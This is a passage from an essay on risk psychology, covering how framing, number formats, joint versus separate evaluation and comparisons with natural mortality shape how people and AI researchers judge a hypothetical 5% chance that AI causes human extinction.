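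In the Swedish study, people's average risk ratings were much the same whether or not they also rated benefits, although the test could rule out only differences of more than half a standard deviation. Merely asking about benefits in a poll about AI may therefore have little effect on how risky people judge it to be. The texts that did change people's judgments of risk gave them information or arguments about benefits, which is closer to telling them that AI might cure most disease.

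### Two dictionaries

The affect heuristic concerns two judgements about a single thing. People also often compare two things, which can change their judgements in a different way.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted to buy a second-hand music dictionary for $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each (joint evaluation), while others saw only one (separate evaluation).

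Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one, which had a torn cover. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, newer dictionary offered more. A gap as large as the second would arise by chance about one time in ten, but the shift between the two ways of judging was far too large for chance to explain.

Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know at once that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it mainly by its cover. When people see both, they can tell that one has twice as many entries, and they give the number more weight. An attribute's *evaluability* is how easily people can tell, without a comparison, whether a given value of it is good or bad. The hypothesis is that hard-to-evaluate attributes gain weight in joint evaluation and easy-to-evaluate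 ones lose weight.

This explanation could have been made up afterwards to fit the dictionary results, so Hsee tested whether evaluability would predict new reversals. In one test, students played employers hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. On a scale from 1 to 4, the students rated how well they understood what the grades meant at 3.7, and what the number of programs meant at 2.1. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average salaries they offered. As predicted, students who saw only one candidate offered more for good grades ($32,700) than for experience ($26,800), while those who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate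 ($33,200) than to the one with good grades ($31,200).

Hsee also showed that information can remove a reversal. He asked students to price two CD players, one that held more discs and one with less distortion in the sound. Few of them knew whether a distortion figure of 0.003% or 0.01% was good. When each student saw only one player, the one that held more discs got the higher price, but when students saw both, the one with better sound did. Hsee told other students that most players had figures between 0.002% and 0.012%, and the player with better sound then got the higher price either way, because students could judge its distortion figure without seeing a second player.

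### When less looks like more

In the dictionary and programmer experiments, each option was better in one respect, so either preference was defensible. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) used cases in which one option was better outright, and people still valued the worse one more when they judged the options separately.

One experiment involved two sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers, of which two cups and seven saucers were broken. That makes 31 intact pieces out of 40, so a buyer could throw away the broken ones and still have everything in the smaller set and seven more pieces. Another experiment compared 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup with 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. These are the average prices students were willing to pay:

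| Option | Judged alone | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 31 intact pieces, 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 24 intact pieces, none broken | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| 8 oz of ice cream, cup not full | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, cup overflowing | $2.26 | $1.56 |

Few people know what 8 ounces of ice cream is worth, but anyone can see whether a cup is full, so people judge the serving by that. This is a bad standard because the size of the cup doesn't change how much ice cream they get. Hsee repeated the ice-cream experiment using life-size drawings without stated weights, and with one cup exactly full instead of underfilled. He got the same reversal. In a related experiment, students thought a friend was more generous for giving a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost up to $50, than for giving a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost up to $500. The generosity ratings were 5.63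 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat, on a scale that ended at 6.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators reported a similar result with human lives. One group judged a safety measure that would save 150 lives, and another judged a measure that would save 98% of 150 lives. The second group supported its measure more strongly, even though it would save three fewer people. People who see only the number 150 can't easily tell whether that is a lot of lives for a safety measure to save. But 98% is close to the maximum, so it sounds like a near-complete success. People who saw the two measures side by side would find the difference of three lives hard to overlook.

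### How bad does 5% look?

Hsee and colleagues' account of how people judge a number without a comparison fits the catastrophe in the 19-to-1 gamble well. Their example is a score on a university admissions test. A reader who knows only that higher scores are better will rate a candidate with 590 about the same as one with 610. A reader who knows that the average is 600 will think the first candidate poor and the second good, but won't distinguish much between 610 and 630. Only a reader who knows the best and worst possible scores will react to every difference.

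People may judge the chance that AI kills everyone in the same ways as the score. Some will have no sense of what a normal chance of extinction is, and they might react to 5% much as they would to 1% or 10%. Others will think that the only acceptable chance is zero. For them 5% is clearly bad, but 0.5% may look nearly as bad because both are above zero. Still others will judge the number by the range they have in mind. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 5% is close to the harmless end, but someone who believes that serious estimates of extinction risk run from 0% to 10% will see it as halfway to the worst estimate.

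These people could all agree that the chance is 5% and still report very different levels of concern. Prospect theory's weighting formula can't account for this, because it gives 5% one fixed weight whatever other risks the person has in mind.

Polls also rarely involve purely separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, since a person who judges one option after another may remember the earlier one and compare. A respondent who has just rated the danger of an asteroid impact has something to compare AI with, even if the pollster didn't intend a comparison.

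### Putting a benefit beside a 5% catastrophe

The affect heuristic gives the more straightforward prediction. Suppose the first pollster, who asks only how concerned people are, adds that AI could cure most disease. People should feel better about AI and so judge it less dangerous, lowering both their concern and their estimate of the risk. If people respond to AI as they do to nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, the drop would be something like the 0.62 points on a ten-point scale that Efendic and colleagues found. That is a modest change, and it may not carry over to AI because those technologies don't threaten everyone's life.

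AI would test the heuristic better than nuclear power in one respect. Learning that nuclear power is widely used gives people some reason to think it safe, while learning that an AI system could cure most disease does not. If people still lowered their estimates of catastrophe, it would be likelier that they felt good about AI than that they inferred its safety from its abilities. They might instead infer that anyone able to build such a system must know what they are doing, so a careful experiment would have to ask about that.

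The prediction is less clear for the second pollster's question. It states the chance as 5%, so good feelings can't lower the estimate unless people disbelieve the figure, though they can still lower concern. But the question also mentions everyone dying, and the heuristic works in the other direction too. In the replication, reading about high risks lowered judged benefits by 1.01 points, more than reading about high benefits lowered judged risks. People who hear about the cures and the catastrophe together might doubt the cures instead of worrying less about the catastrophe. Efendic and colleagues had 192 British participants read about risks and benefits together, but left their answers out of the analysis because they couldn't be used to test the inverse relation.

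Evaluability works differently, since what makes an attribute easier to judge is a second value of the same attribute. A cure for most disease doesn't help anyone tell whether 5% is a high chance, just as the torn cover didn't help students judge the number of entries. To get a comparison on both attributes, people need a second option. Suppose, as an invented example, that they can choose between two AI programmes:

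- a fast one, with a 5% chance that everyone dies and cures for most disease if all goes well
- a slow one, with a 1% chance that everyone dies and cures for a few diseases if all goes well.

Imagine a nurse who knows what the extra cures would be worth but finds small chances of extinction hard to evaluate. If she saw both programmes, she would give the fast one 4 points for its greater benefit and take away 6 for its greater risk. Suppose that an attribute she finds hard to evaluate counts for only a fifth as much when she sees one programme alone. An insurance analyst, by contrast, is used to comparing small chances but finds "most disease" too vague to mean much by itself. If he saw both programmes, he would give the fast one 6 points for its benefit and take away 4 for its risk.

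| Person | Fast programme's lead, judged apart | Fast programme's lead, judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, who finds the risk hard to judge | 4 − (0.2 × 6) = 2.8 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Analyst, who finds the benefit hard to judge | (0.2 × 6) − 4 = −2.8 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The nurse would rate the fast programme higher if she saw the two on different days, but would choose the slow one if she saw them together. The analyst would do the opposite. So a side-by-side comparison can make people either more or less willing to accept a risk from AI, depending on which attribute they couldn't judge before. If they could already judge both, or still can't judge either, the comparison may not change their ranking. Hsee found no reversal when both attributes of a television were meaningless index numbers, but preferences reversed after he explained that one of the numbers was the length of the warranty in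 months.

Researchers could at least find out the direction of the effect. Hsee asked his students whether they had any idea how good a given grade average was, and a pollster could ask whether people have any idea how high a 5% chance of everyone dying is, and how much good a cure for most disease would do. The answers would show which attribute should gain weight. I suspect that for most people it would be the probability, because nearly everyone has seen what disease does and nobody has experience comparing chances of extinction. If so, comparing AI programmes that carry different risks would tend to make people more cautious, while adding a benefit to a question about concern would tend to make them less worried.

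### Which answer to trust

If people prefer A when they judge two options apart and B when they judge them together, which preference should count? Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote an article on such reversals, as counting them among the "most intriguing findings in behavioral science". The joint judgement might seem always better because it uses more information.

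That is surely right for the dinnerware. Nobody would defend paying more for 24 good plates and bowls than for the same 24 and seven more good pieces. Hsee points out that the students who did so weren't being illogical, since none of them had seen both sets. They lacked information that the comparison would have given them. The same applies to saving 147 lives instead of 150, and it would apply to people who were equally worried by a 5% and a 0.5% chance of extinction only because they had never seen the two together.

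Hsee thinks the better method depends on the aim. He favours joint evaluation for finding out which option is objectively better. Judging each option alone may work better for predicting how people will feel about what they end up with, because people usually experience their choices that way. Someone eating an overflowing cup of ice cream doesn't think about a larger, half-empty one. He gives the example of a critic who reads two versions of a novel and recommends the better one. Readers will see only one version, and they might have enjoyed the other more. *General Evaluability Theory* extends this work to cases where people misjudge how much a difference will matter to them or to others.

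This argument applies to only part of the 19-to-1 gamble. People who got their cures would live in one world and soon stop comparing it with the alternative, so a side-by-side question might well exaggerate how much happier they would be. But after the catastrophe nobody would be left to experience anything, so predicting how people will feel doesn't help decide how much weight extinction should get. The case for comparing options is stronger for that part of the gamble.

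The fairness of a comparison also depends on which alternative someone chooses. Hsee advises sellers and job applicants to seek a direct comparison if they beat their rivals on something that is hard to judge alone, and to avoid one if their strengths are obvious. An AI company could use the same advice. If the public had no idea how much good a cure for most disease would do, the company would gain by comparing its plans with those of a rival that promised less. Its critics would gain by comparing the same plans with a slower programme that had a fifth of the risk. Even if both comparisons were truthful, a majority could favour the company's plans in the first and reject them in the second.

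Comparing options can also make people give less weight to considerations that deserve it. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White on a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave them $500 each. When participants compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they judged the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. People can tell that an equal split is fair without comparing it with anything, but they notice the extra $100 only when they compare the settlements. The people who put fairness first were not obviously the ones making a mistake. Someone who refuses the 19-to-1 gamble because she has no right to risk eight billion other lives also has a reason that doesn't depend on a comparison. If a pollster asked her to choose between a 5% risk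 with more cures and a 1% risk with fewer, she might well pick one, but the pollster couldn't tell from her answer that she objects to both.

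## The same risk as a percentage, as odds and as a survival rate

The second pollster told the woman that the chance of everyone dying was 5%. He could have described the same risk as 1 in 20, 19 to 1 against, or a 95% chance that everyone survives. The number format can affect how people react to a stated risk and what number they give when a pollster asks for their own estimate. The largest effect anyone has found for AI is on these estimates.

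### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups who took part: experts on the threats, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. These were the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100:

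| Group and format | From any cause | Caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The last two rows come from the same sample. After the graduates had answered in percentages, the institute went back to them with a list of ten events and their chances. For example, a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. The graduates then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

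The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million deaths on average, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government that believed the 2% estimate would have to treat AI as one of the worst dangers it faces, but if it believed the chance was 1 in 30 million, it could reasonably leave extinction off its agenda.

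The graduates may not have really believed any of these figures. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, doubts that people who give a low number can tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause extinction. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%. She seems to have meant that the chance was low and given the number that came to mind.

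The tiny figures are hard to believe too. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano in the next century at about 1 in 10,000. That is 1,500 times the graduates' second estimate for all causes of extinction together. Existential catastrophe is a somewhat broader category than extinction, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

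The graduates' answers were more consistent about AI's share of the danger. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the percentage version and half of it in the "1 in X" version. This comparison is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. Still, the graduates may have had a fair idea of how AI compares with other threats but very little idea of how large any of them is.

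### The format or the examples?

The institute changed the format and added examples of rare events at the same time, so its survey doesn't show how much each change affected the answers. The graduates were also answering for the second time, and some may have thought harder about extinction in between.

People who commented on the institute's announcement disagreed about the likely cause. One blamed the format. We usually meet percentages in settings like elections, where chances lie between about 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" in settings like lotteries, so each format suggests its own range of answers. Another commenter thought the list of rare events had probably done more, and proposed an experiment that would swap the pairings. Some people would see the rare events as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003%. Others would use "1 in X" after seeing much commoner events, such as rolling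 a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Together with the original conditions, that makes four groups:

| Format | Without rare examples | With rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

If the format caused the drop, people who answer in the form "1 in X" should give tiny estimates even after reading about dice and car accidents. If the examples caused it, people who answer in percentages should give tiny estimates after reading about lightning. Researchers would need new participants for each group, so that nobody had already committed to a number.

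Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in one follow-up, the institute removed the rarest events from the list and asked members of the public again. Several chose the lowest number left. That suggests the examples matter, though "several" could mean a small minority. Karger thought these people might be very bad at judging small chances, or might just want to say that the risk is very low. Someone who means "about as unlikely as anything you can name" will write 1 in 10 million or 1 in 300,000 depending on the list, without having changed their mind about AI.

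An example can make someone's estimate more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was around 1 in 50,000. He warned that examples might not help on average. Researchers can check estimates for stings against death records, but they have no such records for extinction.

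The institute had announced plans for more research of this sort a year earlier. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) proposed asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. A reader suggested having people first choose between broad ranges, such as "1 in 10 to 1 in 100", and then narrow their answer. By September 2024, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people and found that some ways of asking about small chances produced more accurate answers than others. Karger didn't know whether that result would hold up. The institute had not yet tried the list of rare events on experts or superforecasters, and no published study seems to have filled the two empty cells in the table.

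### Counting the bad tickets

The effects are much smaller when researchers state the chance themselves. In an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), people could win $1 by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. They often chose a bowl with 7 red beans among 100 over one with 1 red bean among 10, although the smaller bowl gave them a better chance. This is *ratio bias*, the tendency to see a chance as larger when it is written with larger numbers. The usual explanation is *denominator neglect*, which means focusing on the number of red beans and paying too little attention to the total.

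Yamagishi (1997) found the same effect with causes of death in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*. People thought cancer was riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is almost twice as high.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. When they read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one, 41% refused. A likely reason is that "20 out of every 100" makes readers picture people attacking someone, while "20%" doesn't.

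The chance of drawing the catastrophe from the drum is 1 in 20, or 5 in 100, or 50 in 1,000. If ratio bias holds, people should find 50 in 1,000 the most alarming and 1 in 20 the least. But other experiments have found that chances written as 1 in X seem unusually large. Pighin and colleagues (2011) called this the *1-in-X effect*. People tend to think a medical risk is higher, and worry about it more, when they read that it is 1 in 12 rather than 10 in 120.

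Sirota and colleagues (2014) ran five replications with larger samples, and only two found a statistically significant effect. They pooled their results with the original ones, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 people. The average effect was 0.42 on the scale used earlier for the disease problem. At that size, a typical person who sees "1 in X" gives a higher risk rating than about 66% of the people who see the larger numbers. So the effect is probably real, but smaller than it first appeared.

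This effect may not carry over to AI. It may arise because "1 in 12" makes a patient think of a single unlucky person, who could be her. In the 19-to-1 gamble, the 1 is one possible future out of twenty, in which everybody is unlucky.

Another, more basic problem with "1 in X" is that a larger number means a smaller risk. Grimes and Snively (1999) asked women at a clinic which of two risks was greater. When the risks were 8.9 and 2.6 per 1,000, 73% answered correctly, but only 56% did when the same risks appeared as 1 in 112 and 1 in 384. Some of the graduates in the institute's survey may have made the same mistake by writing a large X to express a large risk. Many of them would have to make it to move the median far, but a survey could easily check for it by asking people to rank a few risks.

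### Ninety survivors or ten deaths

The best-known experiment on describing a risk by survival or by death is about cancer. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, doctors and business students to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some of them read how many people out of 100 would still be alive at three points:

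| Still alive | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read how many would have died. For surgery the numbers were 10, 32 and 66, and for radiation 0, 23 and 78. Of the 247 people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The main advantage of radiation is that nobody dies during treatment, and people seem to care more about this when it is described as avoiding ten deaths than as having 100 survivors instead of 90. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

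In terms of *d*, the difference is about 0.7, well above the 0.437 that Piñon and Gambara found on average for risky choices.

Like the surgery, the 19-to-1 gamble carries a small chance of dying now in return for something better later. More people should therefore accept it when told that everyone has a 95% chance of surviving than when told that everyone has a 5% chance of dying. But the lung cancer patients had no safe option. Most would be dead within five years whatever they chose, so the wording could tip a close decision. Someone who thinks the world is safe without AI can refuse the gamble, and may do so under either wording.

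### Four ways to write 5%

No experiment has compared all the wordings a pollster might use for the 19-to-1 gamble. The predictions below come from research on other risks.

| Wording | Closest evidence | Likely reaction compared with "5%" |
|---|---|---|
| "A 1 in 20 chance that everyone dies" | Violent patients; the 1-in-X effect | Somewhat more alarm |
| "19 to 1 against everyone dying" | None | Unclear |
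| "A 95% chance that everyone survives" | Surgery and radiation | More acceptance |
| "95% safe" | Surgery and radiation, loosely | More acceptance, partly for a different reason |

"95% safe" changes more than the format of the risk, because it leaves out what happens in the other 5% of cases. A listener might think of accidents, or of harm to one person in twenty, and accept a risk that she would refuse if she knew it meant extinction. If the phrase increased support, part of the increase would come from this omission.

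Nobody seems to have tested how people react to "19 to 1 against" for an AI catastrophe. It might reassure them, since it puts the nineteen good outcomes first and reminds them of bets that usually lose. But people who follow horse racing have seen 19-to-1 outsiders win, and someone who doesn't know how odds work might think the catastrophe is nineteen times likelier than survival. The institute's survey doesn't settle this, because its second version asked for a probability, "1 in X", though some commenters called it odds, and let the graduates choose X. A pollster who says "19 to 1 against" fixes the chance at 5%, so respondents can't lower it to 1 in 30 million without rejecting the question's premise.

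An experiment on this wording should therefore ask people to convert the odds to a percentage after they say how concerned they are. If those who converted the odds correctly were still less concerned than people who read "5%", the format itself would be the likely cause. Prospect theory couldn't explain the difference, because it gives a 5% chance the same weight in either format.

### Asking AI researchers

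Experts might be expected to give the same answer whatever the wording. The largest test of that is now three years old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Each researcher who was asked directly about extinction saw one of three versions, which also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

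| Cause named in the question | Researchers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version describes a narrower event than the first. That event can't be more probable, yet the researchers gave it higher estimates. The difference between the means is too large to be explained by chance. Naming a specific cause probably makes extinction seem more likely because it is easier to imagine.

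The researchers were also inconsistent about dates. One group named the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group gave the probability of this happening by certain years. Converted to the same scale, their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. These forecasts date from 2023 and are a poor guide to what researchers expect now, but the gap shows that people who work with probabilities every day can be sensitive to how they are asked for one.

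Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of its questions came from the perspective of people who already believe in the danger. Some asked researchers to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, partly because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk is real, and that at least one survey should ask them.

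Dietterich's objection is weaker for the extinction questions than for the survey as a whole. None of the three versions in the table told researchers to assume anything about future machines, and all allowed an answer of 0%. A separate question, which did include the assumption, asked researchers to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, and the mean was only 9%. If the assumption had inflated the answers, that mean should have been higher than the 16.2% for the first extinction question.

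The mean may be lower partly because researchers had to leave some probability for the good outcomes on the list, rather than considering extinction by itself. But the questions also differed in their premises and in the number of answers they offered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presenting benefits beside a risk.

The version that named a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest estimates, so answering Van Erven's complaint with a more specific survey might have given newspapers a more frightening headline.

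Dietterich's claim that most respondents don't analyze the risk carefully is better supported. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. One of the institute's employees had suggested, when discussing its announcement, that a list of rare events would affect its experts less than the public because most of them already had considered views on the risks. That may be true of people who signed up for a months-long tournament on extinction, but Field's results suggest it is less likely to be true of AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues thought their participants might show the same effect to some degree, but they doubted that examples of rare events would make the estimates collapse, because the researchers who had thought most about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

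Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are still far apart. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three percentage points. It also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% and Ord's estimate of about 10% for AI. Those two estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand, whereas the change of wording in the 2023 survey only doubled the researchers' median.

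In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk gave the first of the three versions of the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' agreement is not independent evidence about the risk, because many of them were probably trained on the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk asked every model for a probability between 0 and 1, so we don't yet know whether a model that answers 10% would answer 1 in 30 million if its prompt mentioned lightning.

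## Comparing a technology's risk with death from natural causes

A 5% chance of dying is easier to judge when compared with the deaths that happen anyway. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of everyone alive, mostly from disease and ageing. This is the world's *baseline mortality*, the rate at which people die whatever anyone decides about AI. At that rate, an average person has a 5% chance of dying within six or seven years. Bostrom's comparison of AI with risky surgery relies on these ordinary deaths. But anyone who compares the two risks this way has to assume that a death counts the same whatever its cause, and most people don't seem to judge risks like that.

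### Starr's yardstick

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out how much risk Americans would accept from technology from the risks they already lived with, a method called *revealed preferences*. He assumed that accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to be useful for prediction (quoted in Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975). For each activity, Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars per person, and plotted one against the other.

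Starr reported three patterns, which he called only "interesting points". Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times (2³) as dangerous. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than those imposed on them by others. They also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a "psychological yardstick" for how much other risk to accept. His evidence for the yardstick included car travel, which became safer as more Americans took it up, until its risk levelled off slightly below that of disease. He thought this level probably reflected what society truly judged acceptable.

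His rules apply at least roughly to the 19-to-1 gamble. Most of the eight billion people exposed would have no say, so the risk is imposed. If disease sets the limit for voluntary risks at about 0.8% a year, the limit for an imposed risk with the same benefit is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 125,000. A 5% chance of dying within one year is 6,250 times that limit. But under the cube rule, a benefit about 18 times as large would make up for the difference, since 18.4³ is about 6,250, and a cure for most disease may well be worth 18 times as much as a car.

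Otway and Cohen checked the cube rule by fitting curves to Starr's data and found an exponent of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for imposed ones. With an exponent of 1.8, the gamble's benefit would need to be about 128 times as large, and with 6, only about 4 times. The two curves also cross, so the data don't support any fixed ratio between voluntary and imposed risks.

Starr had only four data points for imposed risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards because Starr had assigned them no benefit and placed them arbitrarily on the graph. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it, but an estimate based on the industry's output would be about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference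 changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and imposed risks.

His other evidence for the cube rule came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for the work and only a small part for the danger. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour for the work, risk rose with the remaining pay in nearly a straight line. Suppose, with invented figures, that one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another pays $3.00 and has 1.73 times as many accidents. The second wage is 1.2 times the first, and 1.2³ = 1.73, so this looks like a cube rule. But the pay for danger has doubled, from $0.50 to $1.00, so accidents have risen slightly less than proportionally with it.

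The evidence on cars doesn't show that people judge risks by comparing them with disease either. Car travel increased about sevenfold while Americans' disposable incomes increased about fourfold after inflation, so many people may have started driving simply because they could now afford to.

### Asking people what they accept

Starr assumed that people accept the risks they live with. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands whether they accepted the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

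In the repeat, which followed the original closely, some participants rated each activity's benefit to society and others rated its risk of death. They gave a 10 to the lowest item on their list and a 20 to an item twice as beneficial or risky. Everyone then said whether each activity would still be acceptable if it were riskier, was acceptable at its present risk, or should be safer, and if so, how many times safer. Motor vehicles, for example, had a risk rating of 50, and people who had rated risks wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50/7.9 = 6.3.

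| Result | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that an activity should be safer | 50% | 26% |
| Judgements that its present risk is acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Judgements that it could be riskier | 10% | 8% |
| Correlation of benefit with acceptable risk, among people who had rated risks | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| The same correlation, among people who had rated benefits | 0.31 | −0.12 |

The 1978 answers are a serious problem for Starr, because if people think half of the risks around them are too high, the present level of risk can't reliably measure what they accept. They may have lived with a risk because they had no practical way to avoid it or didn't know how large it was. The higher acceptance in 2013 may partly reflect improvements in safety, although the two samples were very different.

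Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk for a greater benefit had more support in 1978, when acceptable risk rose modestly with benefit, than in 2013, when the correlations were slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. But some of the 2013 answers are hard to make sense of. The participants who rated risks gave handguns the highest rating, 77, yet wanted them to be only 1.1 times safer, while they wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. The lack of a correlation is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped trading risk against benefit.

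Neither study found the inverse relation between risk and benefit that Finucane et al. and Skagerlund et al. reported. One reason may be that participants were instructed to judge the total benefit without subtracting the risks. The list also included fire fighting and police work, which people rated as both very useful and very dangerous.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Participants in both studies also rated nine qualities of each risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many ratings, and found that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation.

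*Dread* is highest for risks that are catastrophic, likely to be fatal and frightening at a gut level. *Unfamiliarity*, which researchers usually call unknown risk, is highest for risks that are new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Slovic made both dimensions widely known in a 1987 article in *Science*, and they have since appeared in hundreds of studies.

Car crashes kill far more people than nuclear power does. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants nevertheless gave nuclear power the higher risk rating, even though the instructions told them to consider the risk of dying. Their other ratings suggest why:

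| Rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 50 |
| Involuntary (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Controllable by the person exposed (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Kills many people at once (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Dreaded (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Some of this difference is reasonable. A driver can slow down in the rain, but someone living near a reactor can't do much to prevent an accident. The number of people nuclear power has killed so far is also a poor guide to how many it could kill in one very bad year. Slovic added that people may treat a small accident with a poorly understood technology as a warning of worse ones. A neighbor's heart attack isn't a similar warning about heart disease.

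Unfamiliarity is a less straightforward explanation for concern. In 2013 people rated activities as riskier when they scored higher on dread, but less risky when they scored higher on unfamiliarity. Handguns and smoking, which are well known to kill people, were near the top for risk, while food colouring, which was unfamiliar, was near the bottom. Dread and unfamiliarity together accounted for about 60% of the differences in perceived risk between activities.

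AI wasn't on either list. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would score about as high on dread as anything could, since it would be fatal, involuntary and on the largest possible scale. Disease kills people one at a time, and most of us have learned to live with it. If people judge AI as they judge other hazards, they would probably be more concerned about a 0.8% yearly chance of dying from AI than about the same chance of dying from disease. It is harder to predict how AI's unfamiliarity would affect their concern.

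### Harm from nature and harm from people

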